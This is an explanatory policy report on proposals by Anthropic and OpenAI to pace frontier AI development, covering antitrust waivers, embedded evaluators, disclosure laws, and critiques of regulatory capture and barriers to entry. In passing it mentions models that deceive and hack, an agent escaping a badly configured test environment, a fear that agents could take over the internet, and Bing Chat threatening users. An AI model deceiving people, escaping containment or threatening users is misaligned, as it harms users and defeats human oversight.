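In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a three-step remedy. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about safety from them. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger.

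The first step is to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

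The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to how fast they advance. The third is for democratic governments to seek similar understandings with authoritarian ones. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House did later take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

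In the November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies would also have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.

### Why he wants help with antitrust law

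A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Companies could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making that kind of agreement.

Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train any model above a certain size for six months. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court would first have to classify this one. If the court considered it a "naked" restriction on output, meaning an agreement with no purpose except to limit production, it would hold the agreement illegal without considering any benefits. If the court considered it part of a legitimate collaboration, it would weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a safety justification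 is unlikely to save an agreement of the first type. The firm thinks companies would be legally safer if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own development schedule. But that would not stop one of them from racing ahead, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

In his essay, Amodei therefore asks for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", as quoted by Holland & Knight. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even joint safety testing and information sharing. The law remains unsettled, but OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had already talked with Anthropic and Google, among others, about pausing development, according to the Los Angeles Times.

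A statute that imposed the same limit on every frontier company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves. The waiver therefore matters mostly if Congress doesn't pass such a law. Amodei seems to prefer the statute. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it also covers unwilling companies.

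### OpenAI's proposals and the other companies

OpenAI's post of 9 September overlaps with Amodei's plan but puts national legislation first. Lehane wants Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, and to make developers monitor their models for misalignment. The rules would apply to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, not to startups or most openly released models.

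The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds a compulsory alignment check before deployment to this list. But in Lehane's post, OpenAI introduced that check for its own Astra model before wider internal use, and he does not ask Congress to require it.

Lehane also calls for international standards on when development should slow or stop, but he gives no threshold or length of time. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. In the meantime, Lehane wants frontier companies to develop voluntary standards "with or without government support".

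The two companies differ somewhat over the states' role in regulation. Lehane hopes that states will pass similar laws that Congress can adopt as a baseline, which he calls "reverse federalism", and he leaves open how far states could go afterwards. Amodei opposes broad *pre-emption*, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he says that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits.

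According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed a variation of Amodei's September plan within hours. Miller names no supporters from Meta, but this does not establish that Meta opposed the plan. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was openly sceptical. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told Trump that there had been too much alarmism and that companies could choose to pace themselves.

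### Support from outside the companies

People who don't work for AI companies have made similar arguments for disclosure. California's working group recommended what Bommasani and colleagues call "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules intended partly to produce the information that later rules will need. The group found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in what outsiders know about training data, safety practices, testing before release and effects afterwards. It based its "trust but verify" approach partly on the history of consumer products and energy. It also argued against waiting for proof of harm, because early design choices can be hard to reverse.

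In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work mainly at the think tank Institute for Progress, support more disclosure for a different reason. They are not sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm, and they worry that a new regulatory body could concentrate power in a few companies. They still put transparency about automated AI research first on their list, because it would impose little burden and be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. One can therefore accept the companies' case for disclosure while rejecting their case for pacing.

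Ball wanted disclosure partly as an alternative to regulating how companies develop AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, published in October 2025, he proposed that large developers disclose how they test for and reduce risks, and that states pass no new AI laws of certain kinds for three years. Amodei describes transparency as preparation for stricter rules, but it can also be offered in exchange for postponing them, as in Ball's proposal.

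Although Mowshowitz criticizes the companies, he values the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, because they often reveal things that are alarming or embarrassing for the companies. A report written purely as advertising would presumably leave such things out. He worries about requiring the reports by law, because he does not see how to write the requirement so that a company could not satisfy it with an empty report.

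### Knowing the most and telling the most

The argument from private knowledge shows that the developer knows things legislators need to know, but not that the developer will tell them. If a company runs twenty tests on a model and publishes twelve, the other eight could be trivial, or they could be the reason a competitor's model is safer. A legislator who doesn't know those eight tests exist can't ask about them.

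Companies can exaggerate a danger as well as hide one by choosing which findings to publish. A finding that a model is very good at hacking is frightening, but it also advertises the model's ability, while a finding that the company's monitoring failed for a month has no such commercial use. If companies publish the first kind more readily, legislators will learn more about the dangers of models than about carelessness at the companies that make them.

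The companies' private knowledge is therefore a better reason to compel disclosure than to rely on what they volunteer. The companies partly agree. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help outsiders learn what the companies know if they could look at whatever they wanted, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have so far given them less access than employees have.

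### Sincere and self-interested at once

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares while telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead benefits if everyone has to hold their position, even if its leaders honestly believe the race is dangerous.

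Amodei's wording partly supports this. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reasonable answer to the problem of careful companies falling behind, but it also means today's leaders would lose less by being cautious.

Il Foglio finds Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators credible, because they cost the company money and reduce its confidentiality. It treats the plan's other two steps, which would also bind competitors, as demands. The newspaper mentions the charge that such an arrangement is a cartel, and asks whether the world needs a treaty on the speed of AI to stop an agent escaping from a badly configured test environment. Certified containment and full liability for negligent releases might be enough. Amodei would probably reply that he is worried about the next escape, because he thinks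 that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

The companies' most direct answer to the charge of self-interest is that they have been consistent. Anthropic told the Associated Press, in a report published in the Los Angeles Times, that it has called for regulation for several years, and the record supports this. Even the hostile American Conservative acknowledges that Amodei asked a Senate committee for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023. That was long before the share sale, so the sale cannot fully explain his views. A longer-term commercial interest remains possible, since Anthropic has presented itself as the careful company from the start and would benefit at any time from rules that reward care.

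In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world, and that critics should concentrate on this instead of "messaging and marketing" (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and would make companies wait for approval of their models while China pressed ahead. Sacks objects to the policy itself, so evidence that Amodei is sincere would not answer him.

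OpenAI cannot claim to have been consistent as easily. OpenAI (2025) had warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and compared it to tangling the Space Race in state regulations on transistors. Thirteen months later, the company endorsed four more state bills. Lehane says it reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. He may well be right that the facts changed, but the Hugging Face break-in had also made it riskier for OpenAI to be seen opposing the bills.

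## The critics' case that safety reports set the terms in the industry's favour

A company that writes a safety report chooses which harms to describe. When it also argues for a policy, it chooses which remedies to discuss and who should judge the results. Critics say that companies make these choices to suit themselves, and that legislators end up debating only the options the companies present. This can happen even if the companies are honest. Amodei may be sincere about biological weapons, but a legislator who had read only Amodei would still know little about how armies use AI.

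### Which harms count

Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects to the choice of harms. In the Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, her main example of a neglected danger was military AI, which she said is already used to kill people. She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing future threats than debating data centres, mass surveillance, warfare or its own hacking incidents.

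There is a commercial reason to think she might be right. A company can respond to a future danger with more testing, which it already does. If people object to a military use, the obvious remedy is to stop selling to the military, which would reduce the company's revenue. SB 53 also seems to fit her argument, since its list of catastrophic risks leaves out surveillance and military targeting.

However, legislators could have got that list from people outside the companies. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that they were deeply concerned about severe risks from the next generation of AI. They called SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed, the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Shoker's point about hacking is also weaker than her point about warfare. The companies may have been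 slow to disclose some incidents, but Amodei built much of his September essay around the Hugging Face break-in.

Shoker's claim assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. This is probably true of a single committee with a crowded calendar. But a legislator frightened by a report on biological weapons might also become more willing to regulate AI in general, including AI surveillance. Shoker gives no measurements to show which effect is larger.

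### Which remedies, and who judges

Conrad Stosz complains that the companies would rather pick their own evaluators than ask for more oversight from CAISI, the government's testing centre. His current employer, Transluce, tests models for AI companies and might well gain from their plans, so his criticism does not obviously serve Transluce's interests. Stosz also chairs a forum of evaluators, and he told the Associated Press that even the forum was unsure what Amodei and Altman meant by "embedded evaluators".

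The effect of a remedy can depend on who judges the model. Suppose a company finds that its new model is very good at breaking into computer networks, and calls for independent testing of the next one. This could mean that an evaluator chosen by the company tests the model and writes a report, or that CAISI tests it and can stop its release. A legislator could support "independent testing" without noticing that the company had offered only the weaker version.

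The companies have a reasonable excuse for not relying on CAISI, because they might have to wait a long time for it after the turmoil over its director and its reported stop-work order. Amodei's June proposal also left the government with the final power to block a model. Stosz's criticism applies better to the September promises, which the companies can carry out without any government involvement. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

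### Avoiding the law and changing it

Yew and Judge (2025) give the most detailed version of the critique in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They start from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described two ways to reduce the burden of a law, avoiding it or getting it changed. The developers of file-sharing networks such as KaZaA tried avoidance, by designing software that made copyright hard to enforce. Record companies and technology firms try to change the law when they lobby for different copyright rules.

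Wu treated computer code mainly as a way to avoid the law and lobbying as the main way to change it. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies' protective techniques can do both.

Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to match encrypted records so Google could learn whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said that neither it nor its partners could see anyone's identifiable information. Privacy laws mostly apply to identifiable information, so the encryption protected people from exposure and gave Google an argument that those laws did not apply.

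One example of change concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. In 2021 Google told the European Union that such software was critical to AI innovation and should fall outside the AI Act. The final act exempts many open-source systems, roughly as Google asked, though Yew and Judge don't show that its submission was the reason.

Yew and Judge also discuss Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model helps to supervise other models using a written set of principles. They report that the European Parliament's archive unit states in its documents that the method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules, which no training method can guarantee. This is one of their better examples, because it shows a public body repeating a favourable description of a safety technique as if it were a fact about the product.

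### Rigorous enough to rely on, too young to legislate on

In their central argument, Yew and Judge describe a feedback loop involving the evaluations that companies' if-then commitments depend on.

Suppose a legislator wants to ban the release of any model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. A company replies that it already tests for this and has promised to add safeguards if a model fails. It describes its tests as scientific, which makes the ban seem unnecessary. The legislator then suggests writing those tests into law. The company replies that the science of evaluation is "nascent" and that a statute would freeze methods that researchers will soon replace. Everyone agrees that the science needs more work, so companies, universities and government institutes pay for it. Their research makes the company's tests look more credible, which strengthens its case for relying on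 a voluntary promise.

Each reply is reasonable on its own, but the legislator can go back and forth between them for years without getting a binding rule. Yew and Judge find the confident replies in the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic writes of evaluations that give "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed". Official testing institutes add to the impression of rigour, even though the British one often does not publish its results.

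Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail or that the companies necessarily describe them falsely. They also distinguish framing from pretext. Only a charge of pretext requires showing that an argument hides the speaker's real motive. They mostly accuse the companies of framing, although words such as "wielding" and "strategic" suggest that they suspect pretext.

A company could break the loop simply by applying the word "nascent" to its own release decisions. A test that is too immature to justify a ban may also be too immature to justify a release, so the company would treat an unclear result as a reason to add safeguards. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated unclear results this way for hacking but not for autonomy.

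### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

Yew and Judge cite two documents as evidence for the "nascent" half of the loop. One is an OpenAI comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president on technology. They report that OpenAI called the science of AI risk evaluation "nascent" in the comment and urged the government to help it mature. They date the comment to 2023, but it responds to a request that the agency published in February 2024, as a footnote in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter shows.

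In its comment on that request, OpenAI also called its Preparedness Framework "a science-based approach". It cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, and said the study had found no significant marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already do without the model. OpenAI was reassuring the government with an evaluation while telling it that evaluation was in its infancy. Both statements can be true, since an early test can still be informative. But the pair is very close to the loop that Yew and Judge describe, and closer than anything they quote from Anthropic.

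OpenAI had sent the same agency a comment in June 2023 that fits the critique badly. *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence to build a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and might have to assess its risks before deployment. OpenAI compared this to air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. It asked for a licensing system even though it acknowledged that many questions about testing were still open.

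The other document is Anthropic's letter to Newsom about SB 1047, dated 21 August 2024. Anthropic (2024) wrote that AI safety was a nascent field, which was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge quote this as an argument for a hands-off approach, but the passage appears in the letter's list of the bill's benefits. Anthropic added that the field's immaturity was also a reason to push companies to invest in the science, which it said the bill would do. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

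Yew and Judge could have found better support elsewhere in the same letter. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had told legislators that it did not support SB 1047 "in its current form". The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue detailed guidance and let the state enforce the rules before anyone was harmed. In August, Anthropic explained that it had considered this approach "too rigid, given the nascent state of AI technology". By then the legislature had removed the division and narrowed the enforcement. Anthropic had argued for a weaker bill on the grounds that the science was young, got many of the changes it wanted, and then cautiously supported the result.

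Anthropic also gave a rough date for when its objection might lapse. It told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. Amodei proposed mandatory tests in June 2026, a little under two years later. Giving a date suggests that the company did not plan to use the argument indefinitely.

### The earlier cases of ethics and tobacco

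Critics had made a similar complaint about the technology industry before safety reports were common. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, wrote that the industry tends to support leaving ethics voluntary or requiring technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, and to oppose restricting or banning a technology.

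His clearest example is facial recognition. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley banned their own governments or police from using it, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws, most notably in Washington state, that would require adjustments such as tests for bias. Those tests help if the problem is that the software misidentifies some groups more than others, but they don't address the objection to police being able to identify everyone in a crowd. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar charge that year, accusing companies of "ethics washing", or funding ethical debate to create an illusion of action and so delay regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

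*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with those who protected public health. They set up a council to fund independent research. Most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and some went to projects that might attribute lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

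Abdalla and Abdalla then looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. Funding can influence research without anyone intending it, because academics who need grants have a reason to ask questions that funders like.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their comparison between technology and tobacco companies has limits. The harm from cigarettes is much easier to demonstrate than the harm from AI, and most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. We also know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced them to hand over internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies mean to influence academics without similar evidence. California's suit against OpenAI might eventually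 produce such documents.

A more basic difference is that the cigarette companies publicly denied a danger they privately acknowledged, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI publicise the danger of their own products. The tobacco precedent is a good reason to ask who pays for research and what they leave out, but it is little help in judging whether a company's warning is true.

### Is missing evidence a reason to wait?

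In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examine the argument that legislators should wait for better science. They see in it the "deny and delay" playbook from earlier fights over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, in which an industry casts doubt on a risk and then says there is too little evidence to act. Some of the evidence may never arrive unless a law requires it. For example, when Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

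Their answer depends on distinguishing two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how the developer does it, like a rule on nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because not knowing how dangerous a model is makes it more important for its developer to register it, assess the risks and report incidents. They list 15 such measures, none of which requires legislators to decide in advance which risk is the most serious.

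The measures also affect what companies write down. Lawyers often advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might show the document to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have less to disclose when a legislator asks. The advice no longer works if the law requires every developer to document its risks and lets courts and the public examine the results.

Casper and colleagues were responding to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who had argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague. They also found that five of the 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that the article did not disclose.

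In July 2025, those 17 researchers and three others published a new version of their position that was much closer to their critics' view. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had misused appeals to evidence. They recommended that governments make major developers disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also listed several of their own business ties.

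The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules. The 20 researchers want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, so a model that gives the same dangerous advice as a search engine would not by itself justify a new restriction. Casper and colleagues worry that this standard neglects unprecedented harms, since a system can work well many times before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. Both concerns seem partly right, and neither is a good reason to delay disclosure.

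The "nascent science" argument could therefore justify leaving a particular threshold or test out of a statute, but not opposing reporting duties, whistleblower protection or access for researchers, all of which would help the science to mature. Anthropic accepted much of this in its 2024 letter. It suggested requiring companies to have a safety process without prescribing the contents, although it thought the bill's whistleblower protections were too broad.

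### Spent political will and weak laws

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, has a worry nearly opposite to Shoker's. He thinks extinction is a real possibility and wants governments to act on it. In the Los Angeles Times report, he complained that the companies' talk "is actually a way to sort of dissipate and redirect this political will". On this view, people hear an executive acknowledge the danger and promise to let evaluators in, and they conclude that someone is dealing with it.

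Kokotajlo and Shoker could both be right, since company warnings might draw attention away from military AI and still lead to weaker action on extinction than the warnings would justify. But Kokotajlo's claim is hard to test, because it depends on what would have happened if the companies had said nothing. Political will did not obviously fade in the autumn of 2026, given Senator Sanders's promised bill and Newsom's November recommendations. Kokotajlo might answer that Congress would have passed something by then without the companies' reassurances.

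The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worries more about what happens after a law passes. It warns that weak regulation can be as harmful as none if it "serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior". It most fears a federal law that requires some basic disclosures and stops states from adding anything stricter. Companies could then point to their compliance, and states could no longer act on what the disclosures revealed.

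Ball's 2025 proposal came close to this by including a three-year halt to certain state laws, whereas Amodei's November outline opposed broad pre-emption. AI Now's objection is therefore much stronger against some disclosure laws than others. A disclosure law that lets states go further may still be weak, but it gives them evidence they can use.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some theoretical support to the idea that a weak rule can be worse than none. It uses a game-theory model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both companies, and the creator then decides how much safety and performance to build in. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the company adapting the system can make the final product less safe, while suitable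 standards for both companies can improve safety and performance together. This shows that AI Now's general worry is coherent. However, the model concerns safety standards, and SB 53 mainly requires frontier developers to disclose what they do, so the model does not show that a disclosure law would have the same effect.

AI Now would prefer clear prohibitions on the worst abuses, testing before release, limits on the data companies collect, and stronger antitrust enforcement. Of these, only testing features prominently in the companies' own proposals, and Amodei has asked for possible waivers of antitrust law.

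### How much the critique establishes

Yew and Judge show that safety techniques could help companies weaken regulation. To show that they have done so, one would want to find a legislator who was ready to support a binding rule but changed their mind because of a company's account of its evaluations. Yew and Judge offer nothing that specific, although the changes to SB 1047 are suggestive.

Newsom's veto illustrates the difficulty. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", which sounds like the argument the critics describe. Opponents such as NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, had asked for a veto on the grounds that the harms were "theoretical", whereas Anthropic had told him that the bill was probably worth having. An appeal to missing evidence may well have helped to defeat the bill, but it is doubtful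 that the companies' safety reports were responsible, since those reports describe the same harms as serious.

The science may also really be young, and people with no model to sell have said so. In June 2023 the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* referred to "relatively nascent mechanisms for accountability", though it still urged the government to move quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that regulators want benchmarks to work like crash tests for cars, but that a model's score on a safety benchmark does not indicate how it will behave in the real world. If this is right, legislators should be wary of writing a benchmark into law, and at least as wary of a system card that presents a good score as proof of safety.

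Anthropic had conceded much of this early on. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), it said that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced AI systems, and it proposed to help build an auditing framework that government agencies could implement. The premise that the science is young has therefore led different people to recommend voluntary promises, mandatory disclosure and government audits. A legislator cannot choose among them on that premise alone, and a company that uses it to argue for self-regulation needs to give a further reason.

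The companies' more recent proposals only partly fit the critique. In a November 2025 paper, Yew and Judge described companies steering regulators towards voluntary standards. Less than a year later, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory rules and Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a model's release. Ochigame's middle category, rules that do not conflict much with profits, might still cover Lehane's incident reports and common tests. Amodei's proposal is hard to fit into that category, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would lose a great deal if the government blocked its release.

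Shoker's and Stosz's objections hold up better after this change, because a binding rule can still leave out military use and let the company choose its examiner. Legislators can check a bill for both problems without judging anyone's motives.

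## The competitors' case that safety warnings keep rivals out

Yew and Judge accuse AI companies of using safety techniques to weaken regulation. Other critics say that alarming reports push legislators towards heavy rules that are too expensive for challengers but affordable for Anthropic and OpenAI. Economists call such a rule a *barrier to entry*, a cost or restriction that protects established firms from new ones.

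### Who makes the charge

David Sacks has most often made the case that safety warnings keep rivals out. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI "czar", he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks was answering Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

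On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay on pacing, Sacks told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier," in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that their two companies had a duopoly and could therefore slow down whenever they liked. He told them to "stop pretending" that they needed relief from antitrust law, which he thought they wanted in order to "form a cartel". If they did not slow down on their own, he said, everyone would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

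Sacks now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises an administration that has rejected the slowdown. Gizmodo points out that he is also a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Startup investors tend to do better when startups have fewer rules to follow.

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called the leading companies' request to loosen antitrust law "a cartel by any other name". Karadeglia and Lord report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) that he told an investment summit that AI's risks were real but that the request should raise red flags.

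Cohere sells models that customers run on their own machines, and pitches them to governments that don't want to depend on an American supplier. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had to take them offline for everyone until July. Cohere then had a "huge number of inbounds" from worried companies and governments, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Distrust of Silicon Valley helps Cohere's sales, so Gomez has about as much reason to spread it as Amodei has to spread worry about careless competitors.

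Max von Thun does not sell AI models, but he directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute. The institute campaigns against monopolies, so he is probably inclined to look for concentrated power. He told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that governments should not allow AI companies "to basically form a safety cartel". But he thinks many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held", and he wants public regulation, citing the EU's AI Act as a better approach.

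PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes makes the narrower claim that the calls for caution seem meant to impress investors. PitchBook sells data to private-company investors, and in *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) Rolfes compared the leading developers as businesses. He has no obvious stake in which of them wins, but his job is to read what they say as commercial strategy. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press more directly accused the top companies of keeping rivals out, saying they were "creating a wall or a moat within this sector", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

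### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. In a hypothetical case, a rule adds $1 per customer to a large developer's costs and $4 to its small rivals'. The rivals raise their prices by $3 to cover most of the increase. The large developer can then raise its price by almost $3 without losing customers to them, so it earns nearly $2 more per customer.

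The large developer gains whenever the rule lets it raise its price by more than its own costs have risen. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a temporary loss, as a firm does when it cuts prices to ruin a rival.

But the strategy only works if the rule covers the rivals who hold the price down. If customers can switch to a cheap model from a developer that the rule does not cover, the large developer pays its extra $1 and cannot raise its price. A company that wanted to use safety law this way would therefore care a lot about whether the law covered foreign developers and models that anyone can download.

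### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle offered a political explanation for why such rules pass. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited from the same law, which removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups did not have to meet. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support the politicians who accepted it.

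People who apply the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI usually treat safety researchers as the Baptists and the companies as the bootleggers. The fit is imperfect because Anthropic could be both. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) judges that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that sincerity has also been good for business, since supporting regulation helps Anthropic recruit and keep the best researchers.

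Some people who call for AI safety measures out of conviction work outside the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the software developer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, is a much younger rival of both. His support is some evidence against the claim that pacing is a scheme to keep challengers out.

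Yandle's story is most useful for examining the details of a rule. The Baptist and the bootlegger both want the liquor shops closed, but only the Baptist would also welcome the arrest of bootleggers. Similarly, a company that mainly wants safety and one that mainly wants protection from competitors may both ask for "independent testing" but disagree about which companies it should cover.

### The price of an audit

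Compliance costs can favour large firms even if nobody intends them to. For example, if a hypothetical law required every developer to buy a $5 million safety audit, the audit would cost a firm earning $500 million a year 1 per cent of its revenue, and a firm earning $40 billion 0.0125 per cent. Relative to revenue, the smaller firm's burden would be 80 times as heavy.

Real inspections might cost far more. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion in October. The same amount would be 40 per cent of revenue for a firm earning $500 million. Smaller developers would presumably need less inspection, but a law that made Anthropic's arrangement the standard could ruin them.

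Delay may matter more than fees. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks comparing Amodei's testing plan to the American agencies that approve drugs and aircraft. He says those agencies take years to review new products. A company with older products can sell them while it waits, but a startup with one unreleased model has to keep paying its staff and may run out of money.

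Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Dickinson (2026) makes a scholarly version of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*, citing the economist George Stigler's view that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. He argues that judges applying old, general laws are harder to capture than a new agency. A Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who says Anthropic's Claude wrote most of it, adds that audits are fixed costs, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does.

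Liability has advantages, but it leaves a gap for the very large harms that most worry safety advocates. If a startup with $50 million in the bank releases a model that causes $10 billion of damage, its victims cannot recover most of their losses. The startup also has less reason to be careful than a firm that could pay in full.

### What the laws exempt

The laws passed so far are poorly suited to keeping startups out. SB 53's computing threshold exempts developers of smaller models, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The smaller firm in the audit example earns exactly $500 million, so it would be exempt from those duties, and SB 53 doesn't require audits in any case. Lehane's proposed federal rules would also exempt startups and most openly released models.

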